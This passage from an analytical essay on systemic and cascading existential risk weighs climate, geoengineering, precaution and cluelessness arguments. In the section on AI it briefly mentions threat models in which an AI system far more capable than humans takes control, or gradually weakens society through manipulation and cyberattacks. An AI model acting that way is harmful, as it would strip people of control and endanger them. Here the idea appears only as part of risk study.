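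For the political link, they cite a count of 60 historical incidents that might have led to a nuclear exchange. None did, and they suggest that climate change could matter mostly by making governments worse at defusing such crises. Such an effect would be very hard to detect. If the chance of war per incident rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, another 60 incidents would still be more likely than not to pass without a war.

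Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, called the possibility of worldwide collapse or extinction from climate change "a dangerously underexplored topic". They proposed research on four questions: whether warming could cause a mass extinction of species, how it could cause mass death or illness among people, how vulnerable societies are to cascades of conflict and financial failure, and how to combine the answers into one assessment. They also overlaid maps of projected heat and fragile governments. In one high-emissions scenario, about two billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today, and some of these places have fragile governments. Overlaying maps shows where dangers would coincide, but not whether one would cause another.

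Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal. They agreed that catastrophic risks deserve study but denied that researchers neglect them. They thought researchers already rely too much on scenarios with implausibly high emissions, and that exaggerating the danger is also harmful. Kemp and colleagues answered that extreme outcomes do not require extreme emissions, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected, or societies more fragile.

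Halstead made a related criticism in his exchange with Futerman. Researchers who measured neglect by counting mentions of particular temperatures found little work on warming above 3°C, but he said that searching for RCP8.5, the high-emissions scenario that implies 4–5°C by 2100, gives a different result. The two sides are partly counting different things. A study of wheat yields under RCP8.5 covers extreme warming but not how governments would respond if the wheat failed.

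### Amplification and latent risk

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, extended the approach beyond climate. Their rough benchmark for a global catastrophe is the death of at least a tenth of humanity, so they include disasters well short of an existential catastrophe. Drawing on existing research, they sort the contributors to risk into four categories: hazards, vulnerabilities, amplification and latent risk. Amplification is the process by which a hazard causes far more harm than its direct impact, and latent risk is risk that stays dormant until conditions change.

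One example of latent risk is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The danger is hidden while the spraying continues, but if it stops suddenly, the planet warms very fast. Latent risks also matter after a collapse. Survivors who tried to rebuild industry would find that earlier generations had burned most of the easily reached fossil fuel, although they could salvage metal from the ruins of cities.

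Such combinations may not always make things worse. In the talk he posted as Deogin, Futerman described his own work on a nuclear war that interrupts the spraying. Soot from burning cities would cool the planet, while the loss of the particles would warm it. He thought the two effects would probably partly offset each other, so that the spraying would slightly moderate the war's effects on the climate.

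Arnscheidt and colleagues trace growing vulnerability to more connections, less diversity and more dependence on technology. They illustrate the first with a borrowed image of 100 ladders tied together. Each ladder is less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. If, for example, each separate ladder has a 1% chance of falling in a storm and the tied ladders have a 0.1% chance of falling together, tying them cuts the average number that fall from 1 to 0.1. But it raises the chance that all 100 fall from practically zero to one in 1,000.

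The framework works as a checklist. A government that planned only for hazards can use it to notice that spare capacity and recovery also need attention. It makes no predictions, and Arnscheidt and colleagues state that it is "not a complete causal model". They also admit that talk of "the system" can hide the people responsible. By their figures, 78 companies and states produced the fossil fuels behind more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In such cases, knowing who creates the hazard may be more useful than mapping everything it could affect.

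### How crises become entangled

Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that their framework struggles with hazards that set one another off. For these they recommend the work of Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed a way to analyse several global crises at once. Lawrence and colleagues distinguish slow stresses, which weaken a system, from triggers, which push it into crisis. Crises in different systems can then become entangled by three routes:

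- **Common stresses.** One pressure weakens several systems. A long drought drains both a country's grain stores and its treasury.
- **Domino effects.** A crisis in one system triggers a crisis in another. Importers of grain go bankrupt and bring down their banks.
- **Feedback between systems.** Each crisis worsens the other. Bank failures lead to riots, which frighten depositors into emptying more banks.

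The analyst starts with a description of the crises and works out which causal routes connect them, because different routes call for different remedies. Suppose banks fail and riots break out in the same year. If a drought caused both, rescuing the banks does nothing about the riots. If the bank failures caused the riots, a rescue prevents both. If each worsens the other, the government can reduce both by acting on either.

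Common stresses also make crises more likely to coincide. Suppose a bank crisis and a food crisis each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, both happen in 1% of years. Now suppose drought strikes in one year out of five, and each crisis has a 40% chance in a drought year and a 2.5% chance otherwise. Each crisis still happens in 10% of years, but both now happen in about 3.3% of years.

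This bears on Futerman's disagreement with Ord. According to Futerman, Ord argued in *The Precipice* that a single catastrophe is more likely than two or more together. Ord is right about any given pair, since two events are never more likely to both occur than either one is to occur. But if society can survive either crisis and not both, the danger comes from the pair, and in this example an analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the probability of both by a factor of more than three.

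Researchers have applied an earlier scheme by Homer-Dixon and colleagues to the collapse of Bronze Age societies around 1200 BC. This shows that the categories are usable, but it is an easy test because almost any collapse will involve some stresses and some knock-on effects. A harder test would be to classify a crisis while it is happening, predict which remedy will work, and see whether it does.

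### Scenarios with numbers

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (2024), by researchers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, quantifies combinations of disasters. The researchers began with five stories set between 2025 and 2075: a technological boom that ends in collapse, a climate cataclysm, runaway AI, an escape of synthetic organisms, and a world war. They chose 19 indicators, such as output and trade, and extended each one's past trend to 2075. Then they changed the growth rates to fit each story, by 50% for a severe shock and 30% for a medium one.

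In the model, single disasters mostly slowed growth, and the world recovered within 25 years. When several struck close together around 2050, the world had not recovered by 2075. The researchers concluded that avoiding such cascades is essential.

The second result comes largely from the assumptions. For combined disasters, the researchers switched the indicators from slower growth to outright decline and allowed only a minimal rebound. When every disaster happened, they also made the decline 1.1 to 1.3 times as steep. An invented example shows how much each choice matters, starting from an output of 100:

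| Assumption | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|
| 4% decline every year | 36 |
| 5.2% decline every year (1.3 times as steep) | 26 |
| 4% decline for 10 years, then 3% growth | 104 |
| 5.2% decline for 10 years, then 3% growth | 91 |

Whether the economy rebounds matters far more than how strongly the disasters interact. To show that combined disasters prevent recovery, the researchers would have needed a mechanism that stops it, such as the loss of skilled workers or functioning governments. They wrote that they did not try to trace the chains of cause and effect.

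The paper is also inconsistent about how many disasters would put humanity on a path towards extinction. The abstract gives three to five, and the conclusion gives two or more. In the discussion, severe effects begin only at five to seven if the damage simply adds up. Some details are also hard to believe. In the world war story, nuclear winter cuts output in 2070 to a fifth of its 2025 level, yet output is roughly back at the 2025 level by 2075. That recovery would require growth of about 38% a year while governments across the industrialised world were collapsing.

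The researchers based their recovery times on the Great Depression but did not test the model on other crises. They could have given it data up to 1913 or 1938, added a world war, and compared the result with what happened. They acknowledge that the model covers economic decline but not deaths, so even its worst scenario does not simulate extinction.

### Storylines without probabilities

Futerman prefers scenarios without probabilities. He uses ParEvo, a method developed by the evaluation researcher Rick Davies, to study how solar geoengineering might go wrong. A group of experts receives an opening paragraph about the future. Each expert writes a continuation, then everyone reads the results and chooses a storyline to extend. Storylines that nobody continues end, and the others branch. After several rounds, the group has a tree of possible futures that they can compare and rate.

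Futerman accepts that a detailed storyline has almost no chance of coming true exactly. He compares each storyline to a single point on a probability distribution and hopes that a collection of them will roughly map the distribution. But the storylines are not a random sample. Participants extend the ones that interest them and can see what others have written, so one vivid idea may shape half the tree. If a war breaks out in 12 of 20 storylines, that does not mean war has a 60% chance of happening.

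Storylines are better for testing plans than for estimating risks. Futerman intends to test different schemes for governing geoengineering against a range of catastrophic shocks and look for failures that recur. For example, a scheme might need all its members to agree before it can change the amount of spraying. If it breaks down in storylines about a pandemic, a war and a financial crisis, its designers have found a weakness they can fix without knowing which shock will come. Storylines can also reveal a link nobody had considered.

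A scenario cannot establish that an outcome is likely. A numerical scenario shows what follows from its assumptions, and a narrative one shows at most that people who know the subject find a path to the outcome plausible. Plausibility is an easy standard to meet, since people can tell a plausible story about almost anything.

### Gradual and sudden risks from AI

Many accounts of existential risk from AI describe one decisive event, in which a system far more capable than humans takes control. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a second, accumulative pathway, in which manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken society over many years, until a shock it would once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. In the terms of Lawrence and colleagues, the smaller harms are stresses and the final shock is a trigger. Kasirzadeh supports the idea with a detailed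 thought experiment, so it has the same limits as other storylines. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite her work for the point that AI could contribute to catastrophe well before it matches people at most tasks.

Others have adapted methods from nuclear engineering. In a 2025 framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors list an AI system's capabilities and other features, trace paths from these to harm in society, and assign each path a rough band for likelihood and severity. In the same year, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI took a more numerical approach to cyberattacks, estimating how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they strike, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

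These four quantities multiply. If AI raises each by half, the damage grows to about five times its original level (1.5⁴), whereas adding the increases would give only three times. Interactions between different hazards are harder to include, because twenty hazards form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, any of which might do more harm together than separately. Modelling knock-on effects, such as a run on a bank after hackers have stolen its records, requires still more links. Insurers could compare the cyber models with records of attacks, but no such records exist for an AI catastrophe.

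### Whether complex models yield results

In a comment on Deogin's post, Martijn Klop endorsed Futerman's message but warned that it could become unfalsifiable, because nobody argues against taking complexity into account. Klop asked for a model from complexity science that explains something other models do not, or that outperforms a simpler model on some relevant measure. He suggested several kinds, including simulations of many interacting individuals and network models.

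Another commenter, Naryan, replied that this amounts to asking for the unpredictable in predictable terms. In his experience, people who hear complexity described as a tool miss the deeper change of outlook. He may be right about how people learn, but a funder has no reason to pay for an outlook that nobody can compare with the alternatives.

At least one model has met Klop's standard. In 2015, Boleslaw Szymanski and colleagues used a World Economic Forum survey in which experts rated 50 global risks and the influence of each on the others. They fitted several models to a record of which risks had materialised since 2000. The model in which risks could trigger one another fitted significantly better than those without such effects. This is evidence that connections between risks matter, but it has limits. Someone had to judge when a vague risk such as chronic fiscal imbalance had "materialised",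 fitting past events is easier than predicting future ones, and none of the events came close to an existential catastrophe.

Ord asked whether a complex model adds enough accuracy to justify its costs. It is harder to use and explain, and it may overfit, which means that it matches accidents in the data instead of lasting patterns. He was happy to wait for its supporters to point to important results. Statisticians have an exact version of this trade-off, the Akaike information criterion:

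AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities estimated from the data, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to what happened. The model with the lower score is better. Suppose there are four past crises, each of which either spread or did not. A simple model that gives every outcome a probability of one half gives the whole record a probability of 1/16. A perfect model would give the record a probability of 1, which lowers the score by 2 ln 16, or about 5.5. Each extra quantity adds 2 to the score, so even a perfect model could have at most two more quantities than the simple one and still score better. The usual correction for small samples is stricter. A model of global collapse with dozens of links cannot meet this standard using past collapses alone, so researchers have to test the links separately, on harvests, prices and riots.

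In January 2023, Halstead asked Futerman to set out one example of a cascading process that would lead to a catastrophe, and the exchange ended there. The death spiral described by Beard and colleagues comes closest to an answer, but they don't estimate how strong its links are, so it does not show that the process would end in catastrophe rather than die out.

Futerman had already argued that this kind of demand is inappropriate because, for existential risk, it should take more evidence to show that something will not contribute than to show that it plausibly could. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to investigate, but it works badly for deciding how much to spend, because hundreds of problems could plausibly contribute and they cannot all take priority.

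Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the same Cambridge centre as Beard, gave Ord a concrete example from Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's study of how well island nations would withstand various global disasters. New Zealand produces plenty of food but relies on road transport to distribute it, and the country had closed its only oil refinery. Belfield doubted that an analyst who worked hazard by hazard would have noticed this, and he thought the government could act on it.

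The example supports Belfield's case for starting with a critical system and asking what could stop it. It gives weaker support for complex models, because the path is a simple chain of three steps in which fuel imports stop, lorries stop, and food fails to reach the cities. Reopening the refinery might not solve the problem, because it ran mainly on imported crude oil. Belfield also noted, in favour of the simple approach, that governments, academics and campaigners already divide their work by hazard, and that experts on nuclear weapons barely deal with experts on biological ones. Advice about a single hazard therefore has an obvious recipient.

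### The connected core and the sparse periphery

In Anders Sandberg's picture of a risk network, the complex approach applies to a densely connected core of hazards and the simple approach to the sparse far edge, but the picture does not show how much of the risk is in the core. Suppose hazard-by-hazard analysis finds all the risk outside the core but only half of the risk inside it. The analysis then misses 10% of all risk if the core holds 20% of the total, and 40% if the core holds 80%.

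It is also unclear where a given hazard belongs on the map. An asteroid has many links leading out of it but almost none leading in, since nothing people do makes one more likely to approach Earth. The lack of incoming links suggests placing it at the far edge. Arnscheidt and colleagues, however, argue that the global system mediates almost all catastrophic risk, and they mention asteroids among the hazards it would amplify. A medium-sized impact could ruin harvests, and whether billions starved would then depend on trade, grain reserves and governments. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact without knowing anything about grain markets, but estimating the death toll requires that knowledge.

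Climate change has many links in both directions, since wars and recessions alter emissions and warming affects farms and governments. The probability and consequences of such a hazard both depend on the rest of the network.

An analyst could try to locate the core by counting links on a map drawn by experts, such as the one Szymanski and colleagues used. The count would depend on how finely the experts divided each subject. If they list harvests, grain prices and export bans separately but treat finance as one item, food will seem more central than finance. The analyst can check for this by merging related items and counting again. Hazards that stay in the core under several groupings are the best candidates for the complex approach.

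## Choosing what to do when effects cannot be traced

A government has to decide how much grain to store long before anyone has worked out what a drought could lead to. People who accept that many effects cannot be traced have suggested several rules for making such decisions. A government could make society less vulnerable to shocks in general, stay within limits that seem safe, or refuse any action that might cause irreversible ruin. It could also keep multiplying rough probabilities by rough values and choose the option with the best total.

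### Reducing vulnerability

In the talk he posted as Deogin, Futerman compares a vulnerability to a peanut allergy. Someone can treat the allergy even if they cannot find every peanut. Similarly, a government can build up reserves without being able to predict the next shock.

One such measure can protect against many hazards. Suppose there are ten hazards, each with a 1% chance of striking this century and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. Together they add about one percentage point of risk. Eliminating one hazard removes 0.1 points, while a measure that makes all ten a quarter less likely to end in catastrophe removes 0.25 points. Such a measure may also help against hazards that nobody has listed. According to Futerman, Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-made hazards at 1 in 30, and work on a named hazard does little to reduce that risk.

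*Systemic Cascading Risks* puts this into practice by proposing ways to secure food, water, energy and infrastructure, because unrest often follows when people lose them. The proposals include drought monitoring, emergency foods, shelters that can be built quickly, and substitutes for goods that now come from one place. These foods and shelters would also be useful after a war, a pandemic or a flood. When the post appeared in 2022, only about 5% of climate finance went to adaptation. Belfield, commenting on the talk, said many companies already plan this way, keeping capital reserves and some slack in their supply chains as well as listing hazards.

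However, these measures have effects of their own. The export bans of 2022 were meant to secure food at home, but they made the crisis worse for importers. During the rice crisis of 2008, India and Vietnam restricted exports, the Philippines bought heavily to protect its supply, and the price of rice roughly tripled within months. It fell soon after Japan signalled that it might release rice from its reserves. Stockpiling during the crisis strengthened the feedback loop that Japan's existing reserves later helped to break.

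Substitutes have a similar problem. A second supplier protects a factory but also adds a link to the network, and in Watts's model more links can make a cascade either more or less likely. David Manheim, another commenter, worried that people who see climate change simply as something to stop may support measures that create new weaknesses, such as a more fragile electricity grid. Spare capacity also costs money every year, which is why firms adopted just-in-time production.

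An analyst therefore still has to trace the effects of a reserve or a second supplier. This is usually easier than tracing the effects of an unknown shock, because the government chooses the measure, can start small and can watch what happens. There is little evidence that such measures are worthwhile, though. *Systemic Cascading Risks* admits that nobody has rigorously shown that work on institutional resilience is worthwhile, and calls the belief an intuition.

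### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for nine processes that keep the Earth in roughly the state it has had since the last ice age. They set the limit for carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million, which the atmosphere had passed in the late 1980s. Katherine Richardson and colleagues judged in 2023 that humanity had crossed six of the nine limits.

Futerman compares crossing a boundary to walking into a dark forest. The forest may be safe, but nobody knows, so it is better to stay out. Following this rule doesn't require explaining how crossing the boundary would lead to a catastrophe, so it appeals to people who think such explanations are impossible.

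Halstead told Futerman that the boundaries are "totally arbitrary". He said the people who set the one for biodiversity admit they made it up. (In the 2015 version, it was 90% of the original abundance of species, with an uncertainty range down to 30%.) He added that countries across Eurasia destroyed most of their original ecosystems after the agricultural revolution and did not collapse as a result. He also found it suspicious that a proposed threshold for a "hothouse Earth" was 2°C, the same as the target in the Paris climate agreement. The 2018 paper that proposed the threshold listed ice sheets and other systems that might tip at between 1°C and 3°C, but this range does not single out 2°C.

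Futerman conceded that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, but argued that a line has to go somewhere, and that any line would be arbitrary when nobody knows what lies beyond it. This is a good argument for having a rule. There is nothing special about a speed limit of 70 miles per hour rather than 69, but drivers are safer with a limit than without one. Halstead accepts something close to this, since he thinks boundaries can give negotiators a point to agree on, but he denies that they measure risk.

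The line is partly arbitrary. Suppose that people have lived safely with environmental stress of up to 25 units, and that the system fails at some unknown point between 25 and 100. The figure of 25 comes from experience, but a line drawn above it, at 35 or 40, reflects how much risk a government accepts. If the failure point is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, raising the stress to 40 carries a risk of 15/75, or 20%, which the government can weigh against the benefits. The boundary is then one input to a calculation of expected value. In 2014 Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh moved in this direction by combining the boundaries with the study of global catastrophic risk, focusing on the probability that crossing a threshold leads to catastrophe. Futerman thought that Halstead's report had no convincing answer to Baum and Handoh.

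A fixed line is also a poor guide for people who have already crossed it. Halstead objected that such a line seems to make any further action pointless. In the example, if the system has survived to 40, going on to 55 carries another 15/60, or 25%, chance of failure. Restraint is therefore worth more after crossing the line than before.

### Refusing any risk of ruin

Taleb and colleagues defend a stricter rule, which they apply to fewer cases. Under it, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. The burden of proof falls on those who propose the action. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weaker version, under which a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage.

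Their rule applies when harm could spread worldwide and be irreversible. They call such an outcome ruin, after the gambler who loses everything and can't keep playing. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, because a nuclear accident does limited and fairly well-understood harm. In other cases, such as early suspicions about cigarettes, they accept that people may balance precaution against other considerations.

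Two arguments support the rule. One is that small risks of ruin add up. If an action has a probability p of causing ruin, and people repeat it n times, the probability of ruin is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an action carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin each time, the chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 repetitions and over 99% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any real risk of ruin as certain. The other argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is effectively infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

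The formula assumes a constant risk. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with every repetition, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. People may also take a risk once to end a larger, recurring one. Treating human extinction as an infinite harm is harder to limit to particular actions, because almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to it. Taleb and colleagues exclude ordinary natural variation on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of such events, but no new technology has a record like that.

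Doing nothing can also risk ruin. Futerman considers whether people should slow or stop technological development, given the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that some future invention might make the destruction of civilisation almost certain. He finds MacAskill's answer fairly good: a stagnant society would remain exposed to many existing threats. If both choices carry some probability of an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite either way and cannot be used to choose between them. A government could pick the choice with the lower probability, but it would need the estimates that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

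### Solar geoengineering

Futerman faces this problem in his own research on solar geoengineering. Brightening clouds or spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would probably bring the climate closer to its pre-industrial state. If climate change contributes to existential risk in many ways, cooling the planet could reduce all of those contributions.

But it also adds risks. States might quarrel over who controls the global temperature, which could raise the chance of a war between great powers. Futerman thinks the technology would tie politics and the climate more closely together, so that a political breakdown could become a climatic one much faster than today. There is also a latent risk that the spraying stops suddenly, which would cause rapid warming. Such a stop is most plausible after some other catastrophe, so the warming would hit people who were already in trouble.

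A strict precautionary rule forbids both spraying and continuing to warm the planet, because nobody can show that either is safe. Futerman compares this to being already in the forest, hearing howls, with no safe way to go. He wants to compare all the risks on both sides, but doubts that good methods for doing so exist yet. Even research changes the risks, since it may make deployment more likely, improve the rules for it, or raise tension between states.

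Suppose, with invented figures, that warming adds 0.5 percentage points to existential risk. Suppose also that spraying halves that to 0.25 but adds 0.1 through conflict and 0.1 through the danger of a sudden stop. The total is 0.45, so spraying is slightly better. If conflict adds 0.2 instead, the total is 0.55 and spraying is slightly worse. No one can measure the difference between 0.1 and 0.2, but a mistake of 0.05 points amounts to four million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

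One partial solution is to prefer reversible options. Noah Scales, a commenter under the talk, noted that brightened clouds are local and short-lived compared with particles in the upper atmosphere, which leaves more time to learn from the results. Reversibility is easier to judge than the total effect on existential risk, but it is a clearer reason to run small trials than to adopt either policy.

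### Expected value and unforeseeable effects

Halstead would instead use expected value, even when the estimates are poor. An analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. This lets the analyst compare options when all of them are dangerous, but it does not automatically support Halstead's conclusions. Futerman asked why he shouldn't start with a probability above 1% that leaving the environmental conditions of the past 11,000 years poses a genuine threat to humanity.

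The philosopher James Lenman raised a more basic objection in 2000. In his best-known example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument in steps:

1. Actions that affect who is born, and actions that help to cause them, usually have massive and inscrutable consequences.
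2. Many of the most important actions affect who is born, and a very large number of apparently trivial ones help to cause such actions.
3. The consequences that people can foresee are therefore a drop in the ocean.

One response, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart gave in 1973, is that remote consequences approach zero like the ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this in *Cluelessness* (2016). Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of both their journeys home, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who does different things and has different descendants, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

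The actual effects do not cancel out either. If an action has n unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit of value, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n. For 10,000 effects, it is about 80 units. If the foreseeable benefit of helping the old lady is 1 unit, helping is better than walking on in only about 50.4% of cases.

Greaves answers Lenman by distinguishing what will happen from what someone should expect. The 10,000 effects have an average of zero, so the expected value of helping is still 1. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking on, and any other story about one choice is equally plausible for the other. When the possibilities match, the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation, so the foreseeable effects determine which choice is better.

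Lenman denies that people may give two possibilities equal probability just because they have no reason to favour either. This principle of indifference can produce contradictions, as the example of environmental stress shows. Someone who thinks the failure point is equally likely to be anywhere between 25 and 100 calculates a 20% risk of failure from raising the stress to 40. Someone who spreads the probability evenly over proportional increases, so that the failure point is as likely to be between 25 and 50 as between 50 and 100, calculates a 34% risk. Nothing in the example favours one method over the other.

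Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks that a restricted version must be true. Medical researchers often start from an assumption of this kind when they estimate how likely a drug is to help, and few people see this as a reason to ignore their doctors. Nobody has stated the right restriction precisely. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between harmless and troubling cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

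*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) responds to Lenman with a statistical argument. Even if nobody knows what a particular action will cause, some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, so people have reason to follow strategies based on those patterns. Similarly, forecasters can estimate how often earthquakes happen without predicting each one. In both cases, past patterns may not hold when conditions change.

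### Effects that fade in expectation

The expected effects of an event can fade even though its actual effects may last forever. Suppose that in each decade a stable country has a 20% chance of becoming unstable, and an unstable one has a 30% chance of becoming stable. Two stable countries are identical until a drought makes one of them unstable. The difference in their probability of being unstable starts at 100 percentage points and halves every decade (1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5), so after five decades it is about 3 points. By then the countries may have completely different citizens and leaders because of the drought, but a forecaster would give both nearly the same chance of being unstable.

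If effects fade like this, an analyst can limit the search to the first few decades. The drought adds two expected decades of instability (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), half of it in the first decade. Suppose each unstable decade adds 0.001 to the probability of an existential catastrophe. The drought then adds about 0.002, and only 3% of that comes after the fifth decade.

The catastrophe itself would be permanent, because an extinct species does not recover. An analyst can limit the search for ways the drought might cause a catastrophe to the first few decades, but has to count the loss from one for as long as humanity would otherwise have survived.

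Fading over time is also different from fading with each causal step. Spain's power grid went through many steps of failure in a few seconds, while a single step from a bad treaty to a war may take decades. Higher-order effects become unimportant only if each step weakens the effect or the later steps come after it has faded.

The evidence on how fast social effects fade is mixed. Türkiye's productive capacity recovered within six to eight years of the 1999 earthquake. But the economist Nathan Nunn found in 2008 that the African countries from which slave traders took the most people, relative to their area, are on average poorer today. Some shocks change institutions or trust, and those changes can sustain themselves for centuries.

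### Reasons that point in opposite directions

Indifference does not help when people have specific reasons to expect large, systematic remote effects, but some of those reasons favor one action, others favor the alternative, and there is no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators recommended it mainly because it prevents the deaths of young children. Saving a child also changes the size of the population, because the child may later have children and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad, and the effect could be larger than the benefit to the child. Free health care from outsiders might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. Unlike the stories about the old lady,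 these arguments have no equally plausible opposites, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

Suppose a bednet programme has a direct benefit of 1, and its remote effects are worth either +10 or −10. If q is the probability that they are good, the expected value is

1 + 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 9

The programme is worthwhile if q is above 0.45. Its expected value is −3 if q is 0.3 and +5 if q is 0.7. If the evidence allows any q in this range, it doesn't settle whether the programme is worthwhile, because the expected value could be anywhere from −3 to +5.

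Greaves considers three rules for such a person. A permissive rule allows an option unless some alternative is better for every q in the range, so both funding and not funding the programme are allowed. A strict rule allows an option only if no alternative is better for any q in the range, so both are forbidden. A third rule leaves it indeterminate which of the two is allowed. Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable, but she does not claim to have solved the problem. She also considers the sceptical reply that a rational person settles on one value of q and acts on it.

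The same difficulty can arise outside charity, in decisions such as choosing a job, having a child or going to war. Most people accept some arbitrariness in these decisions, and Greaves leaves open whether they should accept it as readily when trying to improve the world.

Complex cluelessness also applies to the drought policies in earlier examples. A grain reserve may prevent a famine, discourage local farmers from planting, and keep a brutal government in power. An analyst can't assign these effects even odds, because research could reveal something about each.

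### Consequences nobody has thought of

Greaves's problem arises even when people know what the important considerations are. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, also considers consequences that they have never conceived of. He proposes a form of expected value that accounts for this unawareness. Because people can picture most futures only vaguely, they should evaluate each option under every reasonable way of filling in the details. One option is better than another only if it does better under all of them. DiGiovanni argues that no strategy meets this standard when the aim is to do what is best for everyone, everywhere and at all times.

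*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument as three premises. First, to prefer an action for its total consequences, people need grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every consequence, would find it better. Second, they have no such grounds if their understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, their understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions. The conclusion is that they have no impartial reason to prefer any action to another. Honesty, compassion and other values can still guide them.

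DiGiovanni argues that people cannot assume unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel. Not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that the two directions balance exactly, and discovering one new consideration breaks the balance because it gives people information about those they have still missed. A commenter, Robi Rahman, objected that people would then have information about the direction of their error and should correct for it. DiGiovanni replied that this information suggests corrections in several directions at once, and that nobody knows what the overall correction should be.

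DiGiovanni uses the same reasoning against people who ignore effects beyond the first order because they consider simple rules robust. They may assume that the more complex effects are small or cancel out. He sees no reason to believe either, and expects that the complex effects together matter a great deal. An analyst can check how much the higher orders contribute in the linear systems that Leontief studied, but cannot do so for effects that nobody has imagined.

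Critics have also attacked the idea that two options can be impossible to compare. Suppose someone cannot compare a stock of vaccines with either a large grain reserve or a slightly smaller one. They might exchange the large reserve for the vaccines, and then the vaccines for the smaller reserve, because neither exchange seems to make them worse off. They end up with less grain than they started with. DiGiovanni replies that this objection assumes each choice must ignore the earlier ones, when someone who remembers the first exchange can refuse the second.

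Others reply that people who use precise estimates make better decisions in practice, or that their guesses are at least slightly better than chance. Forecasting contests provide good evidence for this, but on questions that resolve within a few years. DiGiovanni doubts that the evidence extends to consequences on a cosmic scale, where nobody has ever checked a forecast. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that his first premise is about what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, and that it allows people to reach that conclusion indirectly. For example, a patient who doesn't understand how two drugs work may still know which one most specialists would choose. The analogy is weaker for the whole future, because nobody can ask the idealised evaluator or look up its earlier verdicts.

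Another response is to bracket, or set aside, the consequences people are clueless about and decide based on the rest. DiGiovanni says this would arguably favour work with near-term benefits, but objects that the result depends on how someone groups the effects. With bednets, a person who brackets population growth but keeps the effect on government may reach a different answer from someone who brackets both.

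The unawareness argument is most persuasive when the goal is to improve the whole future. It is less persuasive for a question such as how a grain reserve changes the chance of famine in the next ten years, because analysts understand more of the relevant mechanisms and can check some of their answers. Estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is an intermediate case. It involves a shorter period and only one outcome, but some of the causal links that lead to that outcome have no precedent.

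### Whether remote effects can justify anything

If remote effects count, people can argue that almost any project reduces existential risk. For example, malaria nets make people healthier, healthier people earn more, richer countries are more stable, and stable countries are better at preventing wars. Someone could make a similar argument for better schools, cheaper housing or a new railway.

*Systemic Cascading Risks* answers by narrowing the claim to risks whose effects grow as they spread, since everything has ripple effects. It therefore recommends securing a few necessities during political crises and does not defend every project that promotes peace or education. This restriction is reasonable in principle because it corresponds to a branching number above 1, but nobody knows the branching number of most social problems. A programme to secure food, water, energy and infrastructure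 also covers much of what governments already do.

A better test is to compare projects, since an nth-order benefit alone is no reason to choose one over another. The story about malaria nets shows at most that they might reduce existential risk, and a critic can tell another in which economic growth pays for weapons. To justify spending on nets this way, someone has to argue that they lower the risk on balance, and by more per dollar than other projects do. If $1 million spent on nets lowers the risk by 1 in a billion, and the same sum spent on preventing nuclear war lowers it by 1 in 10 million, both have a remote benefit, but the second benefit is 100 times as large.

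The same test applies to people who dismiss remote effects. If they fund the project with the largest direct benefit, they assume that its remote effects do not make it worse overall than the alternatives. That may be true when the projects are similar, but the funders still need a reason to believe it.

### Whether cascades change the ranking of risks

Halstead asked Futerman why cascades should change the ranking of the most serious risks. Engineered pandemics and AI could set off cascades too, so adding indirect effects might raise every estimate and leave the ranking the same.

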